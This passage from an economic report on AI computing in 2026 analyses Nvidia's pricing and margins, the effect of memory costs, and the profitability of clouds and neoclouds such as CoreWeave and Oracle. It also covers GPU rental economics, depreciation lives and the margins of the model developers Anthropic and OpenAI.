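Part of the increase comes from selling more kinds of equipment. A Vera Rubin site can include Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, several kinds of networking and a separate chip for very fast responses. For a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio, Nvidia expects each generation of equipment to include about 1.5 million accelerators and bring in $150–200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per accelerator, about three times the usual price of a B200 chip alone, though not all of the difference is a price increase.

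Customers can pay more per gigawatt and still pay less per unit of output. Nvidia says Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the output per megawatt of the last Blackwell systems, while Nvidia's sales per gigawatt rose only 60%. At those figures, the equipment costs about 5% as much per unit of output as before. The 30-fold figure probably describes a favourable case, but even a threefold gain would cut the equipment cost per unit of output by almost half.

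Whether a buyer earns more from that output depends on its price. Kress said the price of a token had fallen nearly 60% since May. If a site produces three times as many tokens and sells each for 60% less, its revenue rises by only 20%. A hardware maker that prices by output therefore also depends on its customers' markets, because a steep enough fall in token prices would reduce what those customers can pay for hardware.

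### Software and networking

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, gives developers a large collection of ready-made code for the company's accelerators. A company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt its programs, test that they still give the right answers, and get them to run as fast as before. Some of its engineers' existing knowledge also becomes less useful.

Switching costs protect Nvidia's price less when the buyer is larger. If moving to a rival's chips cost $50 million in engineers' time and delays, a company that buys $100 million of accelerators would need a 50% discount to cover that cost, while one that buys $10 billion would need only 0.5%. Switching costs rise somewhat with the number of programs a company runs, but much of the work has to be done only once, however many chips it buys.

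Nvidia's description of its market fits this pattern. Huang said in August that the companies outside the largest clouds "don't buy custom chips" and need someone to build the entire system for them. This group, which includes neoclouds, governments and ordinary businesses, accounted for $47 billion of Nvidia's $108 billion in data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. The biggest cloud companies and model developers, which can spread the cost of switching over far more chips, are designing their own.

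If all customers pay the same price, those who are free to leave also give some protection to those who are locked in. A seller who could set a separate price for each customer would charge the small ones more, but raising a single price risks losing Google or Amazon. Many small customers, however, get their computing through a neocloud or a server assembler, which adds its own charge.

CUDA also makes the hardware easier to rent out again. Nearly every well-known model runs on Nvidia's chips, so a cloud company that loses one tenant can look for another across most of the industry, and a lender can count on this when it accepts the chips as collateral. A chip that is just as fast but runs fewer customers' programs is worth less to its owner, even if the owner could easily adapt its own software.

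Nvidia's rack-level networking makes it hard for customers to switch suppliers. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so it is split across many that constantly exchange data while working on the same request. Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 accelerators closely enough to work almost as one machine. A buyer who prefers another company's accelerator also has to replace the connections and much of the software that manages them. Nvidia is now opening part of this system through a partnership with the chip designer MediaTek, which will let customers' own accelerators use NVLink. Nvidia can then sell the connections even when it doesn't sell the accelerator.

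Familiar equipment also saves time. Kerravala reports that the large cloud companies got Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. In an example Kress gave, a one-gigawatt site earns nearly $50 billion a year, or about $4 billion a month. If a rival's equipment took one month longer to get running, it would have to be about $4 billion cheaper to make up for the lost revenue, which is a tenth of what Nvidia charges for such a site. The lost profit would be smaller, since an idle site uses little power. The $50 billion is also Nvidia's own assumption.

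It is hard to say how much of Nvidia's margin comes from software. Kerravala argues that the company is protected by the systems, software and supply chain built around its chips, and that its protection "was never the silicon" itself. AMD's much lower margin could be due to Nvidia's software lock-in or to AMD's systems being slower, and the companies' accounts don't show how much each contributes. The best test would be a rival system that matched Nvidia's output per watt in customers' own data centres. If it still sold only at a deep discount, the discount would be a fair measure of the lock-in.

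### Two mark-ups in a row

When several companies in a supply chain have pricing power, each adds its own markup. This is called double marginalisation, and it can leave both the companies and their customers worse off than if one firm owned the whole chain.

With the earlier demand line, P = 100 − Q, and a cost of 20 per unit, a single firm that makes and sells the product earns a profit of (P − 20)(100 − P). This profit is zero at prices of 20 and 100 and highest halfway between them, at 60. At that price, the firm sells 40 units at a profit of 40 each, for a total of 1,600.

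If the firm is split in two, the upstream firm makes each unit for 20 and sells it at a wholesale price w. The downstream firm pays w and sells to the public at a price P, so its profit is (P − w)(100 − P). This is highest when P is halfway between w and 100, so the downstream firm orders (100 − w)/2 units. The upstream firm anticipates this and chooses w to maximize its own profit, (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is highest at w = 60. The downstream firm then charges 80.

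| | One firm | Two firms in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | none | 60 |
| Price to the public | 60 | 80 |
| Units sold | 40 | 20 |
| Upstream profit | 1,600 in all | 800 |
| Downstream profit | | 400 |
| Buyers' gain | 800 | 200 |

The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. With two firms instead of one, the firms together earn 400 less and the buyers' gain is 600 smaller. This happens even though each firm prices sensibly for itself, because the downstream firm ignores the sales that the upstream firm loses when the downstream price rises. A third firm in the chain would raise the price to 90 and cut sales to 10.

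The model assumes that each firm is a monopolist, that the upstream firm sets a price per unit and the downstream firm then decides how much to buy, and that both have unlimited capacity. The assumption of unlimited capacity is the furthest from conditions in 2026. Suppose the upstream firm can make only 10 units. A single firm with that limit would charge 90, the price at which buyers want exactly 10. With two firms in sequence, the final price would also be 90. The upstream firm would charge the downstream firm 80 and earn 600, leaving the downstream firm with 100. Splitting the chain no longer leaves the public worse off, and the shortage has raised the upstream firm's share of the profit from two-thirds to six-sevenths.

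As long as memory limits the number of accelerators, a second mark-up mostly determines which supplier gets the money. Merging Nvidia with a memory maker wouldn't produce more accelerators next month. The combined mark-ups matter more for the next round of factories, because high prices further down the chain reduce how much memory customers will eventually want, and so how much capacity is worth building.

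Bargaining can remove the problem even when capacity is ample. The two firms could agree on 40 units for a total payment of 1,800. The upstream firm would earn 1,000 and the downstream firm 600, both more than before, and the public would pay 60 per unit. The agreement works because it fixes the quantity as well as the price. Nvidia's long purchase commitments may partly work this way, but Nvidia reports only their dollar totals, which do not show how the gains are divided.

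### The memory squeeze on Nvidia

In November 2025 Nvidia still aimed to keep its gross margin in the mid-70s for the following financial year despite rising memory prices, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. It gave up that aim in August 2026, when Kress told investors to expect 71–72% for the quarter from November to January and 72–73% for the financial year after that. Huang said the company had decided to "rip the band-aid off" after absorbing cost increases, according to Moriarty's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (2026). Nvidia repeated both forecasts in November.

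At a margin of 75%, Nvidia's direct costs are $25 for every $100 of sales, and at 71.5% they are $28.50. If its prices stayed the same, the cost of each unit rose by 14%. If memory made up a third of those costs and nothing else changed, Nvidia would be paying about 42% more for it. Judging by the memory makers' results, their average prices rose much more than that, and long contracts may have protected Nvidia from the rest of the increase.

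The 14% is rough because Nvidia's products are changing at the same time. 王 and 谭 report that Nvidia blamed a small dip in its margin in the quarter to October on early production of Vera Rubin, not on memory. Some of the larger fall may have the same cause, and that part should shrink as production improves. But if Nvidia has already raised some prices, costs must have risen more than 14% to lower the margin this much.

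Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the November–January quarter, so a 3.5-point drop in margin would reduce gross profit by about $4.6 billion. Gross profit would still rise from $86.6 billion to about $93 billion, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue per week would grow by 4% while gross profit per week stayed flat at about $6.6 billion, because higher costs would absorb all the extra weekly revenue. The outcome could well be better, since Nvidia beat its forecast for the previous quarter, with revenue of $115.8 billion against a forecast of $108 billion and a margin of 74.8% against 74%.

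When rent moves from one supplier to another in this way, the company that buys a server pays the same as before, but more of its money goes to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The combined quarterly operating profit of SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division rose by almost $130 billion in a year, far more than this $4.6 billion. Most of that gain must have come from other buyers, including phone and computer makers and cloud companies that buy memory directly, or from memory in Nvidia's systems whose cost Nvidia could cover without lowering its margin.

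Kress said in August that price increases already agreed would take effect in the quarter that begins in February 2027, which would end the arrangement. Shilov (2026) also reports, in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that financial year. If costs stay where they are, raising the margin from 71.5% to 72.5% requires a price increase of nearly 4%. Kress expected memory to become still more expensive, which would require a larger increase.

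The table starts from a price of 100. Its last row is an illustration in which the unit cost rises to 33.

| | Price | Unit cost | Gross profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | 100 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 71.5% |
| Next financial year | 120 | 33 | 87 | 72.5% |

In the last row, Nvidia's costs have risen by 8 and its price by 20, so it earns more on each unit than before the squeeze, though its margin is lower. To keep a margin of 72.5%, a company has to charge about $3.64 for every dollar of cost, so each extra dollar paid to a memory maker adds about $3.64 to the customer's bill. In the linear model above, the downstream firm passes on only half of any increase in its costs. The size of Nvidia's price increases will show which case is closer to the truth. When an analyst raised the question in August, Huang gave no figure.

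## Do companies that rent out AI computing capacity earn high returns?

The largest cloud companies report high and rising profits, while CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, does not yet earn enough to pay the interest on its debt. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit and CoreWeave kept 6%, although both rent out Nvidia's chips. The two companies differ in what else they sell, their borrowing costs, and how much capacity they leased out before rents rose.

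### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The figures below are for July to September 2026. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) figures come from Amazon (2026), and the Google Cloud figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0bn | $17.8bn | 39% | 35% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | $11.1bn | 36% | 24% |

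Microsoft does not publish an operating profit for Azure, its cloud platform. It gives Azure's growth rate and, once a year, its revenue, which passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025. The nearest profit figure is for a wider segment, which also includes server software and had an operating margin of about 43% in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft also reports a gross margin for all its cloud products, including Office subscriptions. That margin fell from 71% to 68% over the year to September 2025, which Microsoft attributed to its spending on AI infrastructure.

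If renting out accelerators were a poor business, cloud margins should fall as AI makes up more of the sales. Microsoft's cloud margin slipped, but those of AWS and Google Cloud rose. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, AWS's revenue grew by $13 billion and its operating profit rose by $6.4 billion, or 49% of the extra revenue. The figure for Google Cloud was 48%. AWS's profit growth may be overstated, because Amazon's 2025 profit was reduced by $1.8 billion set aside for severance pay. If that whole charge fell on AWS, excluding it would lower AWS's figure to about 35%.

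These figures don't show the margin on AI itself, because cloud companies don't report AI separately from the ordinary processors, storage and databases they have rented out profitably for years. Suppose AI brings in a quarter of AWS's revenue. If the older services have a 40% margin, AI's margin must be about 35% to produce the reported total. If the older services have a 45% margin, AI's is only 20%. A five-point difference in the older services' margin, which AWS doesn't publish, would therefore change AI's margin from excellent to mediocre.

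AI customers also buy older cloud services. A company that runs a model on AWS usually keeps its data there, so Amazon earns money on storage too. Some of the profit from AI therefore appears under products other than accelerator rental, and a cloud company could sensibly rent out accelerators at a thin margin to get the rest of a customer's business.

Current margins look better than they will later because most of this year's spending will reduce profits in later years, through depreciation. Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment in the year to September, after deducting proceeds from sales and incentives. If those purchases last eight years on average, allowing for buildings as well as chips, they will add about $26 billion a year in depreciation, or $6.6 billion a quarter. That is more than a third of AWS's current quarterly operating profit, though some of the depreciation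 belongs to Amazon's shops and warehouses. AWS needs fast growth just to maintain its margin. Amazon forecasts growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

### Heavy spending and negative cash flow

Amazon's free cash flow, the cash its business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment, was −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $14.8 billion the year before. Its operations brought in 29% more cash, but its capital spending grew much faster. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The plan includes robots and satellites, but most of the money goes to AI data centres.

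Alphabet, Google's parent company, is in a similar position. Its capital expenditure reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter and its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion in future spending commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some running past 2031. At its current rate, Google Cloud would take almost nine years to bring in that much revenue.

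An investment can have negative free cash flow and still be good. Someone who buys a flat to let spends far more in the first year than the rent brings in, but may still do well. Return on invested capital is a better test. The UK's competition regulator concluded in 2025 that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses had earned returns above their cost of capital for several years. Those returns came before most of the spending on AI computing and mostly from ordinary cloud services, so they are weak evidence about the returns on accelerators.

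Amazon's figures allow a rough estimate of the return on its newer investment. AWS's quarterly operating profit rose by $6.4 billion, equivalent to about $26 billion a year, or $20.5 billion after tax at 20%. If three-quarters of Amazon's capital spending goes to AWS, AWS's share was $158 billion in the latest year and $87 billion the year before. The extra profit is a 13% return on the latest year's spending, but many of the sites built with that money have not opened yet. It is a 24% return on the previous year's spending.

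Investors probably require a return of about 9% or 10% from a company like Amazon, so even the lower figure is respectable. However, the estimate attributes all growth to new investment, including growth in old services that needed little new equipment, and most of the depreciation is still to come. The estimate is decent evidence that Amazon's investment is paying off so far, but it can't show that accelerators would pay off on their own.

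### CoreWeave before and after depreciation and interest

Neoclouds do little besides rent out accelerators, so their accounts give a cleaner view of the business. CoreWeave's margin depends enormously on which costs one counts. Companies with expensive equipment like to report EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. By that measure CoreWeave had a margin of 59% in the second quarter of 2026, after leaving out some costs such as employees' share awards. This is how each $100 of its revenue broke down:

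| | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Running costs, such as power, data-centre rent and staff | $41 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | $54 |
| Adjusted operating profit | $5 |
| Interest | $25 |
| Adjusted net loss, after tax and other items | $22 |

The 59% margin excludes the cost of the chips, which is the main cost of a business that rents them out. It helps a lender see how much cash the equipment produces, but it is almost no help in judging whether the equipment was worth buying. For all of 2025, CoreWeave reported a margin of 60% before depreciation and 13% after it.

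CoreWeave did better in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was $3.66 billion, 42% more than in the second quarter, and the adjusted operating margin doubled to 10.4%, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. With all operating costs included, operating profit was $207 million, but interest was $846 million, and the company lost $709 million.

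CoreWeave's debt had reached $46.9 billion, at an average interest rate of 7.9%. Its adjusted operating profit, at an annual rate of $1.5 billion, was 3.2% of that debt. This percentage somewhat understates the return on its working sites, because CoreWeave has also borrowed for sites that don't yet earn anything. It was using only about 1.7 of the more than 4.6 gigawatts of power it had under contract. But even if half the debt had gone into unopened sites, the profit would be about 6.5% of the other half, which is still less than the interest rate. Including the shareholders' money would lower the return further.

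CoreWeave's operating profit covered 45% of its interest in the third quarter, and the company's forecasts imply about 72% in the fourth. Much of the improvement comes from higher prices, which CoreWeave's managers said they had raised by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. The company raised its forecasts for revenue and profit but not for the power it will have in use, so it seems to expect to earn more from each site.

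New borrowing has become very expensive. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that yields on some CoreWeave bonds recently topped 16% and that its shares lost more than 40% of their value in a month. CoreWeave now expects to get most of its capital for 2027 from customers who pay in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Advance payments were $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than the $2.0 billion of cash that its operations produced in total. Customers' willingness to pay in advance suggests that they want the capacity badly, but CoreWeave will receive no further cash when it delivers what they have already paid for.

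In the third quarter of 2025, Nebius roughly broke even before depreciation and interest on revenue of $146 million, and it lost about $120 million overall. It has grown so quickly since then that those results are a weak guide to its current profits.

### Oracle's thin margins on Nvidia chips

Oracle, a long-established and very profitable database company, has borrowed heavily to rent out AI computing capacity on a large scale. In the quarter to November 2025 it earned an operating profit of about $4.7 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion, several times its interest bill, but its free cash flow was about −$10 billion. As with Amazon, these figures combine AI with older software, so they don't show the margin on either.

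In October 2025 the technology news site The Information published figures from Oracle's internal documents that showed its Nvidia server rentals separately. Oracle took in about $900 million from these rentals in the quarter to August 2025 and kept $125 million as gross profit. That is a margin of 14%, compared with around 70% for the company as a whole. Oracle lost nearly $100 million on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

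Oracle responded about a week later, telling investors that its AI contracts would earn a gross margin of 30–40% over their whole life. It said early margins were low because costs begin when a data centre is ready, before the customer starts to pay.

Both statements can be true. If a contract will eventually cost Oracle $65 for every $100 of revenue, a 14% margin means it was spending $86. The extra $21 would be the cost of capacity waiting for customers, or about a quarter of all the capacity Oracle was paying for. That is a large share, but possible for a company growing very fast. The losses on Blackwell are consistent with this explanation, since Oracle was then just bringing those chips into service. Excluding Blackwell, its gross profit would have been about $225 million and its margin at least 25%.

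So start-up costs probably explain much, but perhaps not all, of the gap between 14% and 35%. Oracle's range is also a forecast that depends on customers paying for six years or so. A gross margin of 35% would be enough for a fair return. On a contract worth $10 billion a year, it would leave a gross profit of $3.5 billion a year. If the equipment cost $30 billion at the start, the average amount invested over its life would be $15 billion, and the annual return would be 23% before administration and tax.

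### What an hour on an accelerator costs

Cloud companies sell computing by the accelerator-hour, which is the use of one accelerator for one hour. The cost of an hour is

purchase cost ÷ (years of use × 8,760 × utilisation) + electricity + operations + cost of capital.

Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours for which a customer pays. An accelerator that costs $50,000 and is rented out 80% of the time has 7,008 paid hours a year. Its depreciation is $1.19 per paid hour if it lasts six years and $2.38 if it lasts three.

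The $50,000 price is close to the actual cost of a Blackwell accelerator and its share of the rack. Each accelerator uses about 2 kilowatts including cooling, so a one-gigawatt site holds about 500,000. Nvidia's sales for that generation are about $25 billion per gigawatt, or about $50,000 per accelerator.

According to its accounts, CoreWeave, which assumes that its equipment lasts six years, spends $41 on running its sites for every $54 of depreciation. At that ratio, if depreciation is $1.19 an hour, running costs are about $0.90. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would make up about $0.20 of that, and the rest would go on data-centre rent, staff and maintenance.

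The owner also has to finance the chip. The money tied up in it averages half the purchase price, or $25,000, over the chip's life. At CoreWeave's average interest rate of 7.9%, financing costs $1,975 a year, or $0.28 per paid hour.

| Cost per paid hour | Six years | Four years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $1.19 | $1.78 | $2.38 |
| Running costs | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Interest | $0.28 | $0.28 | $0.28 |
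| Total | $2.37 | $2.96 | $3.56 |

An owner who borrowed at 16% would pay $0.57 an hour in interest, while one who borrowed at 5%, as a hyperscaler might, would pay $0.18. The 39-cent difference is about a sixth of the total cost over six years, and it gives Amazon and Google an advantage over a neocloud with the same chips and customers.

Current rents are far higher than any of these costs. In early September 2026, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). An owner who paid $50,000 for one and rented it out at that rate would have $41,000 a year left after running costs, and would recover the purchase price in about 15 months. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rent of $9.52 for late November, but this is an "implied" price, probably calculated by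 a different method, so comparing the two figures does not give a reliable rate of increase.

CoreWeave can't be getting these rents on most of its chips, which would explain how it loses money in such a market. If depreciation of $1.19 an hour is 54% of its revenue, its average rent is about $2.20. Its power use suggests a similar figure. In the third quarter it took in revenue at a rate of about $9 billion a year for each gigawatt in use, or roughly $2.60 per paid hour at 2 kilowatts per chip. Both estimates are crude, partly because CoreWeave owns several generations of chips, but they are so far below $6.75 that the conclusion is fairly safe.

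The main reason is that CoreWeave sells most of its capacity under multi-year take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Many of these contracts date from before the shortage. They protect CoreWeave if rents fall, which is why lenders like them, but they also prevent it from charging more when rents rise. CoreWeave's managers attributed part of the improvement in its margin to short-term contracts, which the company can sign at current prices.

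Customers who sign long contracts today still get a large discount. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), from Ornn Data, the research arm of the same trading platform, estimates that a five-year lease on a B200 costs 54% as much per hour as a one-month lease. If the one-month price is about $6.75, the five-year price is about $3.63. If the chip still rented for that much after the lease ended, its owner would make $1.26 an hour over six years of use, a margin of about 35%.

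Newer equipment must rent for more to cover its cost. At Nvidia's expected price of $100,000 to $133,000 per accelerator for its next large site, depreciation over six years would be $2.38 to $3.16 an hour. An owner who relies on today's rents to justify buying at those prices can absorb a much smaller fall in rents than an owner of older equipment.

### How long does an accelerator last?

The cost of an hour depends more on the years of use than on anything else in the calculation. Companies choose the number themselves, within what their auditors accept, and they have changed it several times. These are the lives that the main cloud companies used for servers in late 2025:

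| | Useful life | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | some shortened from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |
| Google | 6 years | lengthened from 4 in January 2023 |
| Microsoft | up to 6 years | lengthened from 4 in July 2022 |
| Oracle | 6 years | lengthened from 5 in June 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | lengthened from 5 in January 2023 |

Nebius depreciated its equipment over four years. Google lengthened the assumed life of its equipment, which reduced its 2023 depreciation by $3.9 billion although the equipment itself had not changed. Amazon shortened its assumed life in 2025, citing the faster pace of AI technology. The two companies buy similar equipment for similar purposes, so their disagreement suggests that nobody knew the right useful life.

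The choice of equipment life matters most to companies with thin margins. If all of CoreWeave's depreciation were on equipment with a six-year life, shortening that to four years would raise depreciation from $54 to $81 per $100 of revenue and turn an adjusted operating profit of $5 into a loss of $22. The real effect would be smaller because some of the depreciation is on longer-lived assets, but it would still eliminate the profit. The choice also makes CoreWeave's and Nebius's margins hard to compare.

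In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the large technology companies of understating depreciation to inflate their profits. He argued that it made no sense for them to lengthen the assumed lives of their equipment when Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profit by about 27% and Meta by about 21%.

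Assuming a longer life for a chip doesn't change its total cost, only when the company reports it. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips every year. With a three-year life, it reports $60 billion of depreciation a year from the third year on. With a six-year life, it reports $10 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $60 billion from the sixth year on. From then on, both methods give the same profit as long as purchases stay level. A longer life raises reported profits while purchases are growing, which is why Burry's accusation was so serious during a boom.

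An old chip still works after a better one comes out, and its owner will keep renting it out as long as the rent is higher than the running cost. The weak point in Burry's argument is that he infers a chip's useful life from the product cycle.

In a note to analysts that November, Nvidia replied that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they use them that long, and that the A100, launched in 2020, was still busy and profitable. Kress, its finance chief, said the chips last because updates to its CUDA software keep making old ones faster. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that the company's A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave had rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

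Burry replied that a chip can be in use without being worth much, just as airlines keep old planes for the holiday rush. Nvidia and CoreWeave also have a financial interest in whether older chips keep their value. Huang joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell shipped in volume, nobody would take the older Hopper chips even for free.

### What rents on older chips show

Rents in 2026 are strong evidence against Burry's argument. The H100, a Hopper chip, rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn in early September, 22% more than a month before. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips had turned to H100s. Ornn Data found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March. Rents on the A100, which is two years older than the H100, rose 20% over the same months, even though the number on offer grew by 13%. Global Data Center Hub reports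 that CoreWeave charged 30–50% more for these two generations in the third quarter than in the second.

The prices are approximate because few people trade in this market and surveys measure different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures for mid-October. Neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. The lower figure is safer to use because advertised prices overstate what owners receive.

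An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and costs $0.90 an hour to run earns its owner about $12,900 a year. If the chip cost $50,000 in 2022, a company that depreciates it over six years now values it at about $16,700 in its accounts. The chip would earn that back in 16 months, well before the six years are up. A three-year life was clearly too short for chips of this generation, since a company using one would have written the chip down to nothing in 2025, a year before its rental price began to rise again.

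One reason for the demand is that much work doesn't need the fastest chip. Long-running AI agents and overnight tests can wait a little for each answer. Ornn Data calculated that producing a million tokens with one open-weight model, which anyone can download, would cost $0.12 on a rented A100 and $0.27 on a rented H100, a newer chip. The two measurements came from different software set-ups, so the exact gap means little. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the A100 is cheap to use only while its owner accepts a low rent.

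But rents on old chips rose because new ones were scarce, so we can infer little from that about rents when new chips are plentiful. H100 rents fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, when supply was catching up. Burry's forecast also covered the years to 2028 and the chips that companies were buying in 2025 and 2026, which they have bought in far greater numbers than they ever bought A100s. Undemanding work can keep a small stock of old chips in use, but there may not be enough of it for a stock many times larger.

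Long leases give some idea of what the market expects. Ornn Data's estimates for leases of different lengths imply that a B200 would rent for about $2.09 an hour in the fourth and fifth years of a lease, or 31% of the one-month price. After running costs, $1.19 would be left, just enough to cover depreciation on a $50,000 chip over six years but not interest. On those numbers, a six-year life is defensible for a B200 but leaves no margin for error. The lease prices are estimates by Ornn's analysts, and nobody has to trade at them.

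When electricity is short, an old chip takes up power that a new one could use. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts with cooling, so at September's rent of $3.28 an hour it earned $2.19 per kilowatt. A B200 rented at $6.75 earned $2.64 per kilowatt after interest and depreciation over six years, so an owner short of power would gain by replacing the H100. If the B200 will last only three years, however, it earned $2.05, and the owner would do better to keep the H100. Owners who can get new chips therefore have reason to replace old ones sooner if they expect the new ones to last longer.

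### Who gets the tenants' money?

CoreWeave fits the claim that suppliers do well while their customers struggle. If four-fifths of its depreciation is on Nvidia equipment, about $43 of every $100 that tenants pay CoreWeave covers the cost of that equipment. At Nvidia's operating margin a year ago, about $27 of that $43 was Nvidia's profit. Lenders receive another $25, and CoreWeave's shareholders lose $22. Nvidia was paid when it delivered the chips, so it keeps the $27 even if the tenants stop paying, while the lenders and shareholders have yet to get their money back.

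Nvidia's prices are high enough to account for CoreWeave's loss. If Nvidia still used its mark-up from before the boom, its equipment would cost about a third less. CoreWeave's depreciation would then fall by $14 per $100 of revenue, and its interest by about $7 because it would have borrowed less. CoreWeave would roughly break even while charging the same rents.

CoreWeave would probably not keep those rents for long. Neoclouds offer much the same chips, and customers can move between them fairly easily. If all neoclouds paid a third less for equipment, some would cut their rents to win contracts, and in time most of the saving would go to customers. Competition normally limits the return of a company that only rents out accelerators to little more than its cost of capital, whatever Nvidia charges. CoreWeave earns less than that because it is opening new sites so quickly and paying so much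 to borrow.

The claim doesn't fit the hyperscalers well. Their margins are high, their estimated returns on new investment look adequate or better, and they can hold out for a good price because moving a company's data and software to another cloud is slow and expensive. Part of their profit is probably lasting economic rent from those switching costs, which existed before the boom. They also avoid part of Nvidia's margin by designing some of their own accelerators. Only they know how much they earn from renting out Nvidia's chips alone.

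During the shortage, cloud providers with capacity to rent out at current prices have earned extra profit on chips they had already bought. Nvidia can take some of that profit, even before the shortage ends, by charging more for its next generation of chips. Where providers had already signed long contracts, the gain went to their customers. A model developer that reserved B200s for several years at $2.20 an hour now pays about a third of what a new customer pays for the same chip.

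## Do the developers of AI models earn back what they spend on computing?

Anthropic took in about twice what it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and made a small operating profit. OpenAI still spends about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% and OpenAI's was −109%, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Both companies' adjusted figures leave out some costs, mainly the cost of paying staff in shares. Slok's average of −59% for model developers gives the two companies equal weight. Their combined third-quarter margin is −31%, a smaller loss because Anthropic is now the larger company.

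The evidence on Anthropic is much better than the evidence on OpenAI. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, amended it in November and then sold shares to the public. OpenAI's figures come from press reports about documents for its investors.

### What a developer's revenue has to cover

Most of a developer's money goes on inference, training, staff, and the share of the price that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep when they sell its models through their cloud platforms. The cost of inference grows with customers' use. Training includes the runs that produce a finished model and the many experiments and failed attempts before them.

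Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports $5.6 billion of that spending and $11.6 billion of the revenue in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion and $4.7 billion for the first. The amounts in the table are rounded.

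| Per $100 of Anthropic's revenue | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $72 | $48 |
| Staff, resellers and all other operating costs | $64 | $44 |
| Operating profit | −$35 | $8 |

Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, points out that Anthropic was spending $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing bill was four times as large. Part of the improvement comes from scale, since a training run costs the same however many customers use the model.

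Anthropic reported revenue of 2.08 times its computing bill in the second quarter. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that the bill includes the cost of training new models, so this ratio is not a gross margin. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put Anthropic's direct cost of sales at $2.4 billion for the half-year, which gives a gross margin of 85%. Anthropic had 45% of its revenue left after paying for all computing, including training, but made a loss of 4% of revenue after all operating costs.

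The 85% gross margin is probably a little high. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud platforms, and Anthropic counts the full price those customers pay as revenue. If the platforms kept 20%, they received about $1.6 billion in the half-year. Including that in the $2.4 billion of direct costs would leave very little for the computing behind $16.3 billion of sales, so Anthropic probably records most of it as a selling cost instead. Treating it as a direct cost would lower the gross margin to about 75%, close to the 70% or more that Nishball and colleagues estimated in May.

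Hardware makers may earn more from Anthropic's sales than Anthropic does. Anthropic earned $8 of every $100 that customers paid it in the second quarter. The hardware makers earned about $12 of that $100, if half of Anthropic's computing bill pays for hardware and the makers keep half of that as operating profit.

### Profitable models, unprofitable company

A developer can make money on every request, and on every model it trains, and still report growing losses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a 2025 interview. Suppose each model costs four times as much to train as the one before. In the year after its training it brings in three times what it cost, and a third of that revenue pays for inference. Every model then returns twice its training cost. In billions of dollars, the developer's accounts look like this:

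| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Inference | Training the next model | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
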